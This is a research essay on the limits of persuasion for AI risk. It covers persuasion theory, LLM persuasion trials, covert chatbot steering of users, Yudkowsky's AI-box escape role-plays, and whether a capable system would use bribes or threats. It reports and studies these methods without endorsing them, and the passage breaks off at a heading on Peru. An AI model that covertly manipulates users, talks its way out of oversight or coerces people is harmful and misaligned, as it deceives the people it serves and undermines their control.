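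The basic model leaves out the time that listening takes. The judge gets 70 cases right if she acquits everyone. With the prosecutor's favourite investigation, she also gets 70 right (30 convictions and 40 acquittals), so she has no reason to sit through it. Che and colleagues show that persuasion can fail completely for this reason. A listener who expects to learn nothing useful walks away at once, so the speaker has no chance to prove her wrong. If listening is only a small burden, other outcomes are also possible, ranging from the best result the speaker could get to full disclosure of the truth.

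Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) tested this kind of model in the laboratory and found that people's behaviour changed in the direction the theory predicts, but that not everyone behaved exactly as predicted. The theory is therefore a better guide to what makes persuasion easier or harder than to how often it will succeed.

For a very capable speaker, the most important assumption is that he cannot change what the listener wants. The judge's threshold is 0.5 because she considers the two mistakes equally bad. If the prosecutor could convince her that freeing a guilty person is three times as bad as convicting an innocent one, her threshold would fall to 0.25 and she would convict all 100 defendants without any evidence. The proof does not rule this out, because it covers only persuasion through evidence.

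Tadepalli's *Bayesian persuasion* applies the model to worries about persuasive AI. A full calculation requires a list of all the possible states of the world, which Tadepalli expects nobody could produce in most cases. So we know that persuasion has a limit for an ideal listener, but we can't calculate that limit for Ana.

### Why persuasive facts are hard to find

A speaker has to work out which facts to mention, even when the listener never asks why she is hearing some facts and not others. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, treats this as a computational problem. The problem is to decide whether some selection from the speaker's list of facts would raise the listener's belief in a particular claim above a given threshold.

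The facts cannot be judged one at a time, because each can change what the others mean. If Ben knows the name of Ana's manager, he is more likely to be a colleague, but not if Ana has also heard that the staff directory leaked. There are about a billion possible selections from 30 facts, and about a billion billion from 60.

Wojtowicz concludes that the problem is "NP-complete". This means that a computer can quickly check whether a given selection works, but no known method quickly finds one in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. To see why the problem is hard, suppose each fact Ben could mention removes some of Ana's doubts but also makes his story slightly less likely. He then has to remove all the important doubts with only a few facts. Deciding whether a few groups can together cover everything on a list is a classic NP-complete problem, and it is a special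 case of Ben's problem.

Wojtowicz's own proof starts from a related puzzle in which no two groups may overlap. It wrongly assumes that if no item belongs to all the chosen groups, then no two of them overlap. The groups {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3} share no single item, yet every pair overlaps. The conclusion is still correct, because the argument from covering a list doesn't need that assumption.

The result limits what speed alone can do. If Ben could only try every selection in turn, a computer a million times faster would let him handle only about 20 more facts. But the result is about the hardest cases, and Wojtowicz points out that others are easy. For example, someone who wants to make a number look high can report only the highest measurements. A speaker also doesn't have to search blindly or succeed every time. Mathematicians, for instance, find many proofs even though finding proofs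 is hard in the same technical sense.

The difficulty of finding a persuasive selection of facts does not protect the listener either. It helps explain why people accept arguments they could not have put together themselves, and why law firms and campaigns have employed so many clever people. A faster or more skilful persuader would find some selections that those people miss. Ana can check that Ben's facts support his story, but finding the one omitted fact that would discredit it may be as hard for her as finding the right selection was for him. If no selection would convince her, however, more computing power will not help him.

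### How persuasive a speaker could become

People who discuss the risks of advanced AI use the word "superpersuasion" for an ability to persuade far beyond that of any human. Some of them include bribery, blackmail and drugs. Including these methods makes it much easier to argue that superpersuasion is possible, but shows little about what words can do. Even without them, the claim that superpersuasion is possible can mean very different things.

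| Level | What the speaker could get Ana to do |
|---|---|
| Below an ordinary person | Accept a well-supported fact, but not do much because of it |
| Ordinary person | What a friend or a good car salesman could get her to do |
| Charismatic leader | Devote her life to a cause she had never considered |
| Charismatic leader for everyone at once | The same, while millions of others each hear a version made for them |
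| Hypnotic | Some things she would never normally do, by means that nobody understands |
| Complete control | Anything her body can do, such as picking up an axe when she hears a certain noise |

AI systems have already passed the second level in some settings. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found them more persuasive than skilled people. But persuading someone in a conversation is still much easier than getting her to give up her job and her friends for a cause.

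The economist Bryan Caplan has said he is confident that not even the greatest intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself. In his view, "words don't work that way". He is very probably right about the ten words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^40 possible ten-word messages, so even if one of them would work, nobody could find it by trial and error. But his example combines a very short message, an extreme act and a man determined not to be moved. A speaker who has a year of daily conversations, or who wants only a password, faces a much easier task, and Caplan's claim has little bearing on such cases.

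Caplan's example also suggests more generally that intelligence may not make up for a lack of means. A chess program far better than any human would probably still lose to a decent amateur if it started with only half its pieces. A speaker limited to text can't look trustworthy, turn up at the door or be hurt by a refusal. Ana may send her mother flowers partly because her mother will be sad if she doesn't, but she can close a laptop without upsetting anyone. These limits are a good reason to expect less from a single message to a stranger. They are a weaker reason to expect less from an AI system that people consult every day about their health and their marriages, and that can also speak and produce video.

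The speaker also has to know his target. A prosecutor who slightly misjudged the judge's threshold got no convictions, and Ana's mind is far more complicated than a single threshold. If an AI system could predict her replies accurately, it could try thousands of openings on a simulated Ana before speaking to her. Her emails and posts would help, but they don't record how she reacts when someone tries to change her mind. An AI system could learn that only by trying to persuade many people and seeing what happened. Hiring people for this would be expensive, but a company whose chatbot already talks to hundreds of millions of people could do it much more cheaply, for example by recording which messages led them to buy something.

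Much of what looks like persuasion is exchange, and a speaker with nothing to give cannot use it. In June 2025 a writer for Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, promised to try hard to settle a bet as "no" and invited users to change the writer's mind. Users tried arguments, threats of bad reviews and pictures of cats. The writer settled the bet as "yes" after people pledged about $4,000 to charity. Several other appeals helped, including a family joke, but the donations seem to have mattered most. The writer noticed that when one side tried harder, so did the other.

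People may also have evolved to resist persuasion. Humans have long lived among others who wanted to exploit them, and anyone who believed everything would have done badly. There was no such pressure to be good at algebra, so a machine might outdo people at mathematics long before it outdid them at persuasion. The argument is plausible, but our ancestors only had to deal with other humans, usually ones they knew. People evolved an appetite for sugar that made sense when sugar was scarce, and they eat too much of it now that it is plentiful. Defences against lying neighbours could fail in a similar way against a patient, friendly machine that never gets tired. People warn each other about new tricks, but this works much better against a method used on everyone than against one used once, in private.

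### Why the best human speakers may not be the limit

Arguments for superpersuasion often start from the fact that people's preferences are inconsistent. Ana might refuse to lend a colleague her password but agree to "just log him in", or say no in the morning and yes after a bad afternoon. A speaker who knew this could get her to agree by choosing the right wording and moment, without changing any of her firm beliefs. This probably works best where she has no settled view. Her inconsistency gives much less reason to think she would hand over a password if doing so would send her brother to prison.

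Another argument that AI could surpass human persuaders is that people already differ enormously in persuasiveness. A few have built cults or taken over countries, while most struggle to persuade even their own children. If such similar brains produce such a wide range, it would be surprising if the best human persuader were also the best possible one. But we can't tell how much of the range is due to skill. Lenin spent years in exile with little influence before a war gave him his chance. Hardly any leader has risen to power repeatedly in different countries, as someone with a general gift for it might. A patient AI system could also wait for a crisis, or support several ambitious people and drop those who made no progress. It would then succeed by choosing well among people who already wanted power, which is different from being able to persuade any given person.

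A better argument is that a speaker may have many possible targets. Suppose a speaker needs only one of 300 employees to help, and has a 1% chance of persuading each. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Caplan's resistance doesn't matter if one of the other 299 agrees. Some people are also much easier to influence than others, and a few have developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots, though this doesn't show that anyone could have chosen what they came to believe. The calculation fails if the first person approached reports the attempt and the company warns the other 299. Secrecy and the number of people who must agree are therefore at least as important as the speaker's skill.

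These arguments make it quite plausible that a machine could match the most charismatic people, and do so with many listeners at once. That would only require more of a known kind of influence. There is much less support for the idea that a machine could reach the hypnotic level. Ordinary hypnosis seems to need a willing and suggestible subject, and some subjects may just be playing along, so supporters of the strongest claims need evidence from something other than ordinary hypnosis.

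### The AI-box role-plays

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, set out to show that a confined AI could persuade a person to release it. He played the AI in a text-only conversation, and a volunteer who was sure he would not release it played the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky was not allowed to offer him anything of real-world value. The first two gatekeepers let him out. By his own account, Yudkowsky then played three more games for thousands of dollars, winning one and losing two.

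Three wins out of five is impressive for someone who was not a superintelligence, since the gatekeepers could always say no. But Yudkowsky's rules kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can tell what persuaded them. A gatekeeper might have decided, for example, that a win for Yudkowsky would make people take AI risk more seriously. The gatekeepers also all knew that they were talking to a man and that nothing would escape if they gave in.

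The act itself was also tiny, since the gatekeeper only had to say that he was letting the AI out. A prison guard who opens a real door risks his job and other people's lives, and prisoners seldom persuade one to do it, though they have years to try. The games are good evidence that people overestimate how firm they will be in an argument, but they are weak evidence about serious acts and almost no evidence about the top two levels of the scale. In January 2023, a man reported that a chatbot had won him over in a similar way, but he had first asked it to play his girlfriend.

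### Images and rewards chosen by machine

A weakness in AI systems gives some support to the idea of complete control. Someone who has the internal settings of an image-recognition program can calculate tiny changes to a picture that make the program mistake, say, a vase for a cat. If human brains have similar weaknesses, the right sounds or words might make a person respond in a way someone else has chosen.

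Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues tested part of this idea in 2023. They showed people two copies of the same picture, each altered to fool a computer in a different way, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. In some of the pictures, the brightness of each point had changed by no more than 2 steps on a scale of 256. People chose the copy altered towards "cat" somewhat more often than chance, so changes designed to fool machines also slightly affect human perception. But the volunteers had to choose one of the two pictures, and the experiment did not test whether the changes could alter what people believed or did.

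An experiment by Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan (2020) tested whether a machine could steer people toward one of two options. Volunteers repeatedly chose between the options on a screen, hoping for a reward. The machine, which had learned from earlier players, decided which options would carry a reward on each turn, but had to give both the same number of rewards overall. People still chose the target option about 70% of the time. The machine assigned that option's rewards to turns when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other option's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose that one.

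The machine had found a hidden way to influence people that a human designer might have missed. But the players had no reason to prefer either option, so they sensibly chose the one that had paid them. This was closer to a clever use of incentives than to persuasion. The method also needed many rounds with immediate feedback, whereas someone who wants Ana's password may get one attempt.

Neither experiment gives a reason to expect a sound that makes someone pick up an axe. Nobody can read the settings of Ana's brain the way an attacker can read a program's, and her thoughts may depend on too many small things for anyone to predict them for long. Researchers have triggered and stopped seizures in rats, but they had to make particular brain cells sensitive to light and then shine light into the brain to activate them. Flashing images can cause seizures in people without any surgery, and in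 December 1997 an episode of the cartoon Pokémon sent hundreds of Japanese children to hospital. But a seizure is a breakdown of the brain's normal activity, and such a breakdown is far easier to cause than a sequence of useful movements.

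## Trials of how far conversation moves people

Experimenters can measure how far today's speakers move people, though nobody can settle by argument how persuasive a speaker could become. The largest trials use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model can follow the same instructions in thousands of conversations. In text, the best models have now been more persuasive than every group of human speakers that researchers have compared with them.

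### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a partner who tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. Each participant got a human or an AI partner at random and was not told which. The chats lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

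The researchers made an unusual effort to find good human persuaders. They held a tournament in which 1,154 members of the public tried to persuade strangers, and invited roughly the best tenth to face the AI. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. After the AI beat them, 43 returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The last group was 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

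| Speaker | Shift towards the speaker's position, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | 13 to 14 points, depending on which experiments are combined |

The best individual human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points. Most speakers held fewer than 30 conversations, so the experiments could have missed one exceptionally persuasive person, but they showed no sign of many. The AI was also more persuasive on all ten policy issues. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after one conversation with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

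### Speed, length and the number of claims

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In the second experiment, the researchers added an AI that had to write at roughly the debaters' speed and length. Under these limits, the AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

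With the same amount of text, the AI persuaded people as well as a very good human did. Its advantage came from being able to produce far more text in the same time. This matters for the debate about superhuman persuasion because the AI did not seem to use any words that would work on people when a good debater's would not.

Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasiveness depended on the number of factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI speakers, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Whether participants thought a speaker had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that speaker's claims that were false.

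The evidence for this explanation is good but indirect, because the researchers did not vary the number of claims alone. Participants also felt less understood by the restricted AI and enjoyed talking to it less, though these ratings fell only about half as much as ratings of its arguments.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports results that fit the explanation less well. The researchers compared telling models simply to persuade with telling them to persuade with information. Asking for information made Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok somewhat more persuasive, but it nearly halved the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5, from 20 percentage points to 11. The researchers also had an AI rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies, and the use of sources and numbers had no clear relationship with how far people moved.

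Urging people to do something concrete, such as calling their state representative, was the strategy most closely associated with a change of view. That may be partly because a chatbot is more likely to suggest this to people who are already changing their minds. Making more claims probably helps most speakers, but telling a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive.

### What makes one model more persuasive than another

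*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Neither the size of the model nor the amount of information it had about each person made the biggest difference to how persuasive it was, though people who expect AI to become extremely persuasive often expect this to come from one or the other.

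| Change to the AI | Added persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in its initial training | 1.6 points |
| A later version of the same model (GPT-4o), with different further training | 3.5 points |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Having a second model pick the most promising of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.3 points |
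| Giving it information about the person | 0.4 points |

If the trend in the first row continued indefinitely, raising the effect from 14 points to 30 only by making the model larger would take about ten billion times as much computing power. Better training and instructions take much less. A model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when a second model chose its replies. So the ability to persuade is unlikely to stay with the few companies that can afford the largest models.

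The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most effective choices would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.1 points. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% across all the conditions. This may be because a model told to give many supporting facts runs out of true ones. The inaccuracy itself does not seem to have helped. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

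Earlier trials found much smaller effects. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues tested GPT-4 on Americans in May 2024 and found that it moved their views on immigration and schools by 2.5 to 4 points. Neither a conversation nor a message tailored to the reader clearly did better than one generic message. Bocconi University describes a study of 24 models in which a single AI-written message of about 200 words moved opinions by 5.77 points, about as much as one written by a human. The larger models were hardly more persuasive than the small ones, and the university's article suggested that persuasion by a single message might be near its limit.

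That may be right about single messages, but it was a poor guide to how persuasive AI could be in conversation. In the Science study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a message it had written, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. The trials used different countries, issues and measures, so progress in AI doesn't explain all of the rise from about 4 points to about 14. It probably explains some of it, since two versions of the same model tested in the same experiment differed by 3.5 points.

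### Signatures, donations and purchases

Because moving a slider on a survey takes little effort, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

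Telling the model to provide information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. Combining all the techniques was the most effective, at 23.7 points. The changes of opinion came mostly from people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. It may be easier to get people to act on a view they already hold than to change their view.

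In the fourth experiment comparing AI with expert humans, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human experts were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is too large to be due to chance, but the confidence interval for the canvassers runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the ratio of about three to one is only rough. The canvassers were also working in text, without the face and voice they normally rely on.

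AI had an even larger effect on what people chose in a shop. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of ebooks to pick a book from a large catalogue. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

| How the sponsored books reached the reader | Readers who chose one | Average accuracy in naming the promoted books |
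|---|---|---|
| High in ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| From a chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| From a chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, but readers still chose a sponsored book nearly twice as often as with the search results, and few noticed the persuasion.

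However, the choice mattered little to most of these readers. When they were later offered a dollar in exchange for their book, more than 60% in every condition accepted. The chatbot did not significantly change how many people kept their book. It steered people between books that most of them valued at less than a dollar, which fits the idea that people are easiest to influence where they have no settled preference. The result is weak evidence of how they would respond to a chatbot recommending something with higher stakes, such as a mortgage.

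### How quickly the effects fade

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their experiments. In the three experiments on political views, 2,782 people rated their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversation.

| Speaker | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect five to ten months later | 95% confidence interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
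| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About 14% of the AI's effect remained, and the humans' effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. When the researchers gave people from the fourth experiment another £1 about four and a half months later, they could not detect an effect on donations from either the AI or the canvassers.

Most of the fading seems to happen early. In the Science study, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. If the effect had kept shrinking by about 60% a month, only 1% would have remained after five months and almost nothing after ten. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small part of the change lasts much longer than the rest.

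That small part also helps to answer a common objection to these trials, that participants just say what researchers want to hear. Participants might do this a minute after the conversation, but they are much less likely to remember, ten months later, which view a stranger had wanted them to take.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Researchers paid people to have all the political conversations described so far. In ordinary use, either the user or the chatbot has to bring up politics. In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and users quickly noticed. A company that wanted to influence its users secretly would have to be less obvious.

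Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what a careful company could achieve. They built a chatbot with the features of a commercial one and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks, when people had got used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

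- The covert group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It could do so only where the subject came up naturally, and at most once in a conversation.
- The control group used the same chatbot without these instructions.
- The open group also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

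The experiment ran for eight weeks, and the researchers paid users to have at least ten conversations a week. They chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs and money.

Covert argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation moved views by roughly 21 percentage points and covert argument by roughly 1, an effect so small that it could easily be zero.

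One reason is that many people in the covert group never encountered the argument. After five weeks, only a third of them had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to every group's chatbot to create more openings for the subject. Even so, 40% of the covert group never encountered it, and it came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

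But this explains only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. If hearing it had moved each of them by 0.36 SD, the average effect would have been about 0.18 SD. The actual effect was less than a fifth of that. The argument was also weak when people did hear it. In a typical covert conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it came to 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical open conversation. Both problems come from the need for secrecy, because a chatbot that changes the subject or argues at length reveals its purpose.

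Compared with the control group, the users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more inclined to persuade, and said they were slightly less willing to keep using it. But they did not trust it less or use it less during the experiment, so the commercial penalty might be small.

The comparison also somewhat exaggerates the advantage of open persuasion. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but the effects of many of the covert arguments had days or weeks to fade before they were measured. If the open conversation's effect faded at the rate seen in the British trials, it would be about 0.14 SD after a month and 0.05 SD after ten months. One conversation would still have shifted people's views, which eight weeks of hints did not do.

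Covert persuasion worked much better in the bookshop, where the chatbot did not have to raise the subject because every reader had come to ask which book to choose. A chatbot probably has much more hidden influence over decisions that people bring to it, such as what to buy or which doctor to see, than over subjects it has to bring up. In late September 2026, only about 0.5% of Americans' conversations with Claude were about elections or voting.

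A campaign could argue openly instead, but then people have to agree to listen. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, described different kinds of campaign contact to 3,600 people in the United States and Britain. People thought less of contact that openly aimed to persuade them, and less of contact by an AI than by a human. They also trusted the organisation behind it less. The use of AI did not consistently make them less willing to take part. They were judging descriptions rather than real conversations.

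### What campaigns achieve in real elections

Researchers had been measuring political persuasion for decades before chatbots existed, and had mostly found very small effects. In 2016 Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the US presidential election on 34,000 people. They concluded, in the words of their article's title, that *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*. Velez and colleagues note that their covert chatbot changed how much people liked a candidate by about as much as a campaign advertisement does.

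Conversations with an AI persuade people more than advertisements do. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, a video of up to a minute raised support by 13.5 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents, and a conversation with an AI raised it by 20.3 points. On the minimum wage, the effect was 5.9 points for the video and 13.6 for the conversation, though the video figure came from an earlier study. The AI could argue at much greater length, typically writing about 600 words.

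These figures look larger than the 14 points in the British experiments partly because they count how many people support a policy, so someone who moves from neutral to slightly in favour counts as fully converted. The open conversation about basic income raised the share of supporters by 21 points, but it moved people's average position by only 0.49 on a five-point scale, or about 12 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The American and British results are close when measured in the same way.

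Votes are much harder to change. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments on campaign mail, phone calls, visits and advertising with nine of their own. Their best guess is that contact in the last two months before a US general election changes the choice of about one voter in 800. They think the evidence allows for at most one in 175.

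They argue that by then voters know which party each candidate belongs to and have heard the arguments that matter to them. The results support this. Campaigns had a clearer effect, about 3 points, on referendums, where the ballot has no party labels. Contact long before an election often had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect had disappeared by polling day.

Much of the difference between 14 points and almost nothing may therefore come from what the researchers asked and when. In the AI trials, they asked about policies for which many people had not heard the arguments, and measured the answers within minutes. Canvassers moved people's views by 6.9 points in the British text chats, but their visits near an American general election have had roughly no effect on votes. The countries and questions differ, but if AI lost as much of its effect in the field, an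 AI twice as persuasive as a canvasser would still change very few votes.

In Kalla and Broockman's own experiments, the canvassers spoke to the voters face to face, so failure to deliver the message does not explain their poor results.

### Whether the figures show a ceiling

Selection, expertise, prize money and coaching together raised the effect of a short conversation with a human only from about 5 points to about 10. The AI exceeded 10 points by writing more. If researchers had tested only humans, they could easily have concluded that about 10 points was the most a short conversation could achieve. The human results reflected how fast people can type and recall facts, and the AI's 14 points may likewise reflect the methods of 2026 more than how far its listeners can be moved.

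Moving people further may be harder, however. In the British experiments, an increase from 12 claims to 37 was associated with about 4 more points of change. The relationship was roughly logarithmic, so tripling the claims again, to 111, might add about 4 more. But the AI's side of a typical conversation was already about 1,800 words, which takes an ordinary reader seven or eight minutes, and three times as much would take more than twenty. The reader's time and patience would then limit further gains, unless the AI could find better claims instead of more of them.

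The trials are least informative about how long a change could last, because nearly all tested a single conversation, while many people now talk to the same chatbot every day. If each conversation moved someone by 13 points and 40% of any change remained a month later, one conversation a month would eventually keep the person between about 9 and 22 points from the starting position. That assumes the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful once the person has heard all the arguments. Velez and colleagues found that people who heard more covert arguments, made as passing remarks, were no more persuaded. Nobody has reported a similar trial of repeated open conversations.

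The trials have hardly tested for beliefs and acts that no speaker can bring about. None of these speakers asked for more than a signature, a pound or a choice of book. Votes in general elections come closest to a real limit, since almost no kind of contact seems to overcome party loyalty, but the experiments on them did not use AI. No trial has asked an AI to get someone to betray a friend or empty a savings account. The trials therefore don't show whether Ana could be talked into giving Ben a password that would send her brother to prison.

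The average of 14 points in the British experiments probably reflects many people moving a little rather than a few changing their minds completely. The AI beat the human speakers in 45 of the 49 groups of participants, and knowing about the individual added less than half a point. These results suggest that most people respond to much the same arguments. But comparisons between large groups would not reveal the one person in a thousand who will do almost anything a chatbot suggests.

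These short trials also leave out people who would never have started the conversation. Participants had signed up for paid surveys and agreed to read what a stranger sent them, so the results can't show how well an AI would persuade someone who closes the window after the first message.

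## Whether changing values or incentives works better than threats

If Ben can't persuade Ana to give him her password, he can still offer her money or threaten her. Some people expect that an AI system much more capable than Ben would rarely bother with the threat. Their case has four premises:

- Coercion is costly, and for many aims it is unreliable.
- A capable system could get the same results more cheaply by changing what people want or what they stand to gain.
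- It would have the access, time and resources to do this.
- It would choose the cheaper means.

If all four premises are true, such a system would have little need for threats or torture. The evidence on interrogation supports the first premise well, except where coercion has almost no downside for the coercer or the target certainly knows a fact that is easy to check. Whether the other three hold depends on how good the alternatives are.

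*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) takes as a starting point the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's chapter "Bribery and terrorism compared". Baliga and Ely argue that, under certain conditions, payment is better than torture for obtaining information. *ASI Already Knows About Torture*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a superintelligence would have no need for exotic threats, such as torturing simulated minds, because ordinary threats against someone's family or career would take fewer resources and work better. The essay compares threats only with other threats, not with payment.

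### Buying information in small pieces

In Baliga and Ely's model, torture obtains little because the torturer cannot convince the prisoner either that the torture will stop if she talks or that it will continue if she doesn't. Small payments avoid both problems.

Suppose again that Ana has a 60% chance of knowing 100 locations, but that each is now worth 2 units to Ben and 1 to her. In each period he offers her 1 unit for one location. She loses nothing by accepting, and he gains 1. If he finds out that she knows more, he isn't tempted to press her harder, because he has to pay for every further location. If she knows nothing, she has nothing to sell and he pays nothing. Neither has to trust the other much, since either would lose at most one small instalment if the other broke a promise.

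If Ben does this with 100 such suspects, he gains 100 units from each of the 60 who know something, or 60 per suspect on average. If he used torture instead, and each period of it reduced his gain by 1 unit, the same model implies that he would gain at most 1 unit per suspect. But if he could bind himself to 100 periods of torture for anyone who stayed silent, he would gain 80 per suspect. A perfectly believable threat would therefore be better for him than payment in this example, because the informed suspects would tell him everything they know without being paid.

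Payment also has limits. If each location were worth as much to Ana as to Ben, as in the earlier version of the example, Ben would gain nothing by buying one. A committed believer may value a secret more than any buyer does. Paying for claims that nobody can check also rewards people for making things up. And part of a password is useless, so Ana can't sell it bit by bit. Either Ben has to pay first or Ana has to tell first, unless someone they both trust holds the money.

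The most important condition for payment to work is that torture must be impossible. If Ben can use both, he will want to switch from paying Ana to threatening her as soon as she sells him the first location, because he then knows she has information and a successful threat saves him the money. Ana can foresee this, so she refuses the money. A system could therefore find it harder to buy anything from people who know it is willing to hurt them.

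De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2013), in *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks*, give a more general reason why payment suits this problem. They think threats in law work best when everyone can comply about as easily as everyone else, because then everyone does and nobody has to carry out the threat. But if the authorities don't know who can comply, they end up punishing people who can't, whereas a reward would just go unclaimed. Interrogators are usually in this position because they don't know which prisoners have anything to tell them.

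De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci point out that some older legal systems used the threat of torture to get information about crimes, whereas modern ones offer money or shorter sentences. That change is only weak evidence that rewards work better, since people also came to think torture was wrong.

### What American spies wanted

Espionage provides a test with real secrets. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a report for the US Defense Department, used public sources to classify the motives of 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences.

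| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Resentment, usually about a job | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| A wish to please someone | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Coercion, such as blackmail | 7% | 0% | 0% |

Coercion was the main motive of only five people, all of whom began spying before 1980. Convicted spies have good reason to mention blackmail because it excuses them, so Herbig is unlikely to have missed many cases among these 209. But the table doesn't show how often blackmail works when it is tried. Foreign agencies may seldom try it, perhaps because they fear the target will report them. The sample also leaves out spies who were never caught.

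Far more people were motivated by money than received any. Of the 50 people who began spying in 1990 or later and whose payment Herbig could establish, 34 received nothing. Across all three periods, about half of the unpaid were intercepted before they could hand anything over, and about a quarter were acting for a country or a cause and didn't ask for money.

Some of those who were paid received little. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman, collected information for a contact in the Chinese government. One of his sources was James Fondren, a retired air force officer trying to start a consulting business. Between 1997 and 2008, Fondren wrote about 30 papers for Kuo's contact at $800 to $1,500 each, or roughly $24,000 to $45,000 in total. During that time he went back to work for the military and regained his Top Secret clearance. Prosecutors later said that the papers repeated classified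 reports. Fondren's payments resemble the small, repeated ones in Baliga and Ely's model.

Kuo didn't have to change what Fondren wanted, because Fondren was already looking for clients. Another of Kuo's sources, a Pentagon weapons analyst called Gregg Bergersen, hoped to become a well-paid consultant. Kuo offered him a future partnership, paid for trips to Las Vegas and told him the information was going to Taiwan. The spies who acted out of loyalty mostly seem to fit the same pattern, since a foreign agency can use an attachment they already have. And 60% of those who began spying after 1990 were volunteers. Espionage is therefore good evidence that incentives can obtain secrets, but not that a recruiter can give someone new values.

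### What it cost to buy Peru's institutions

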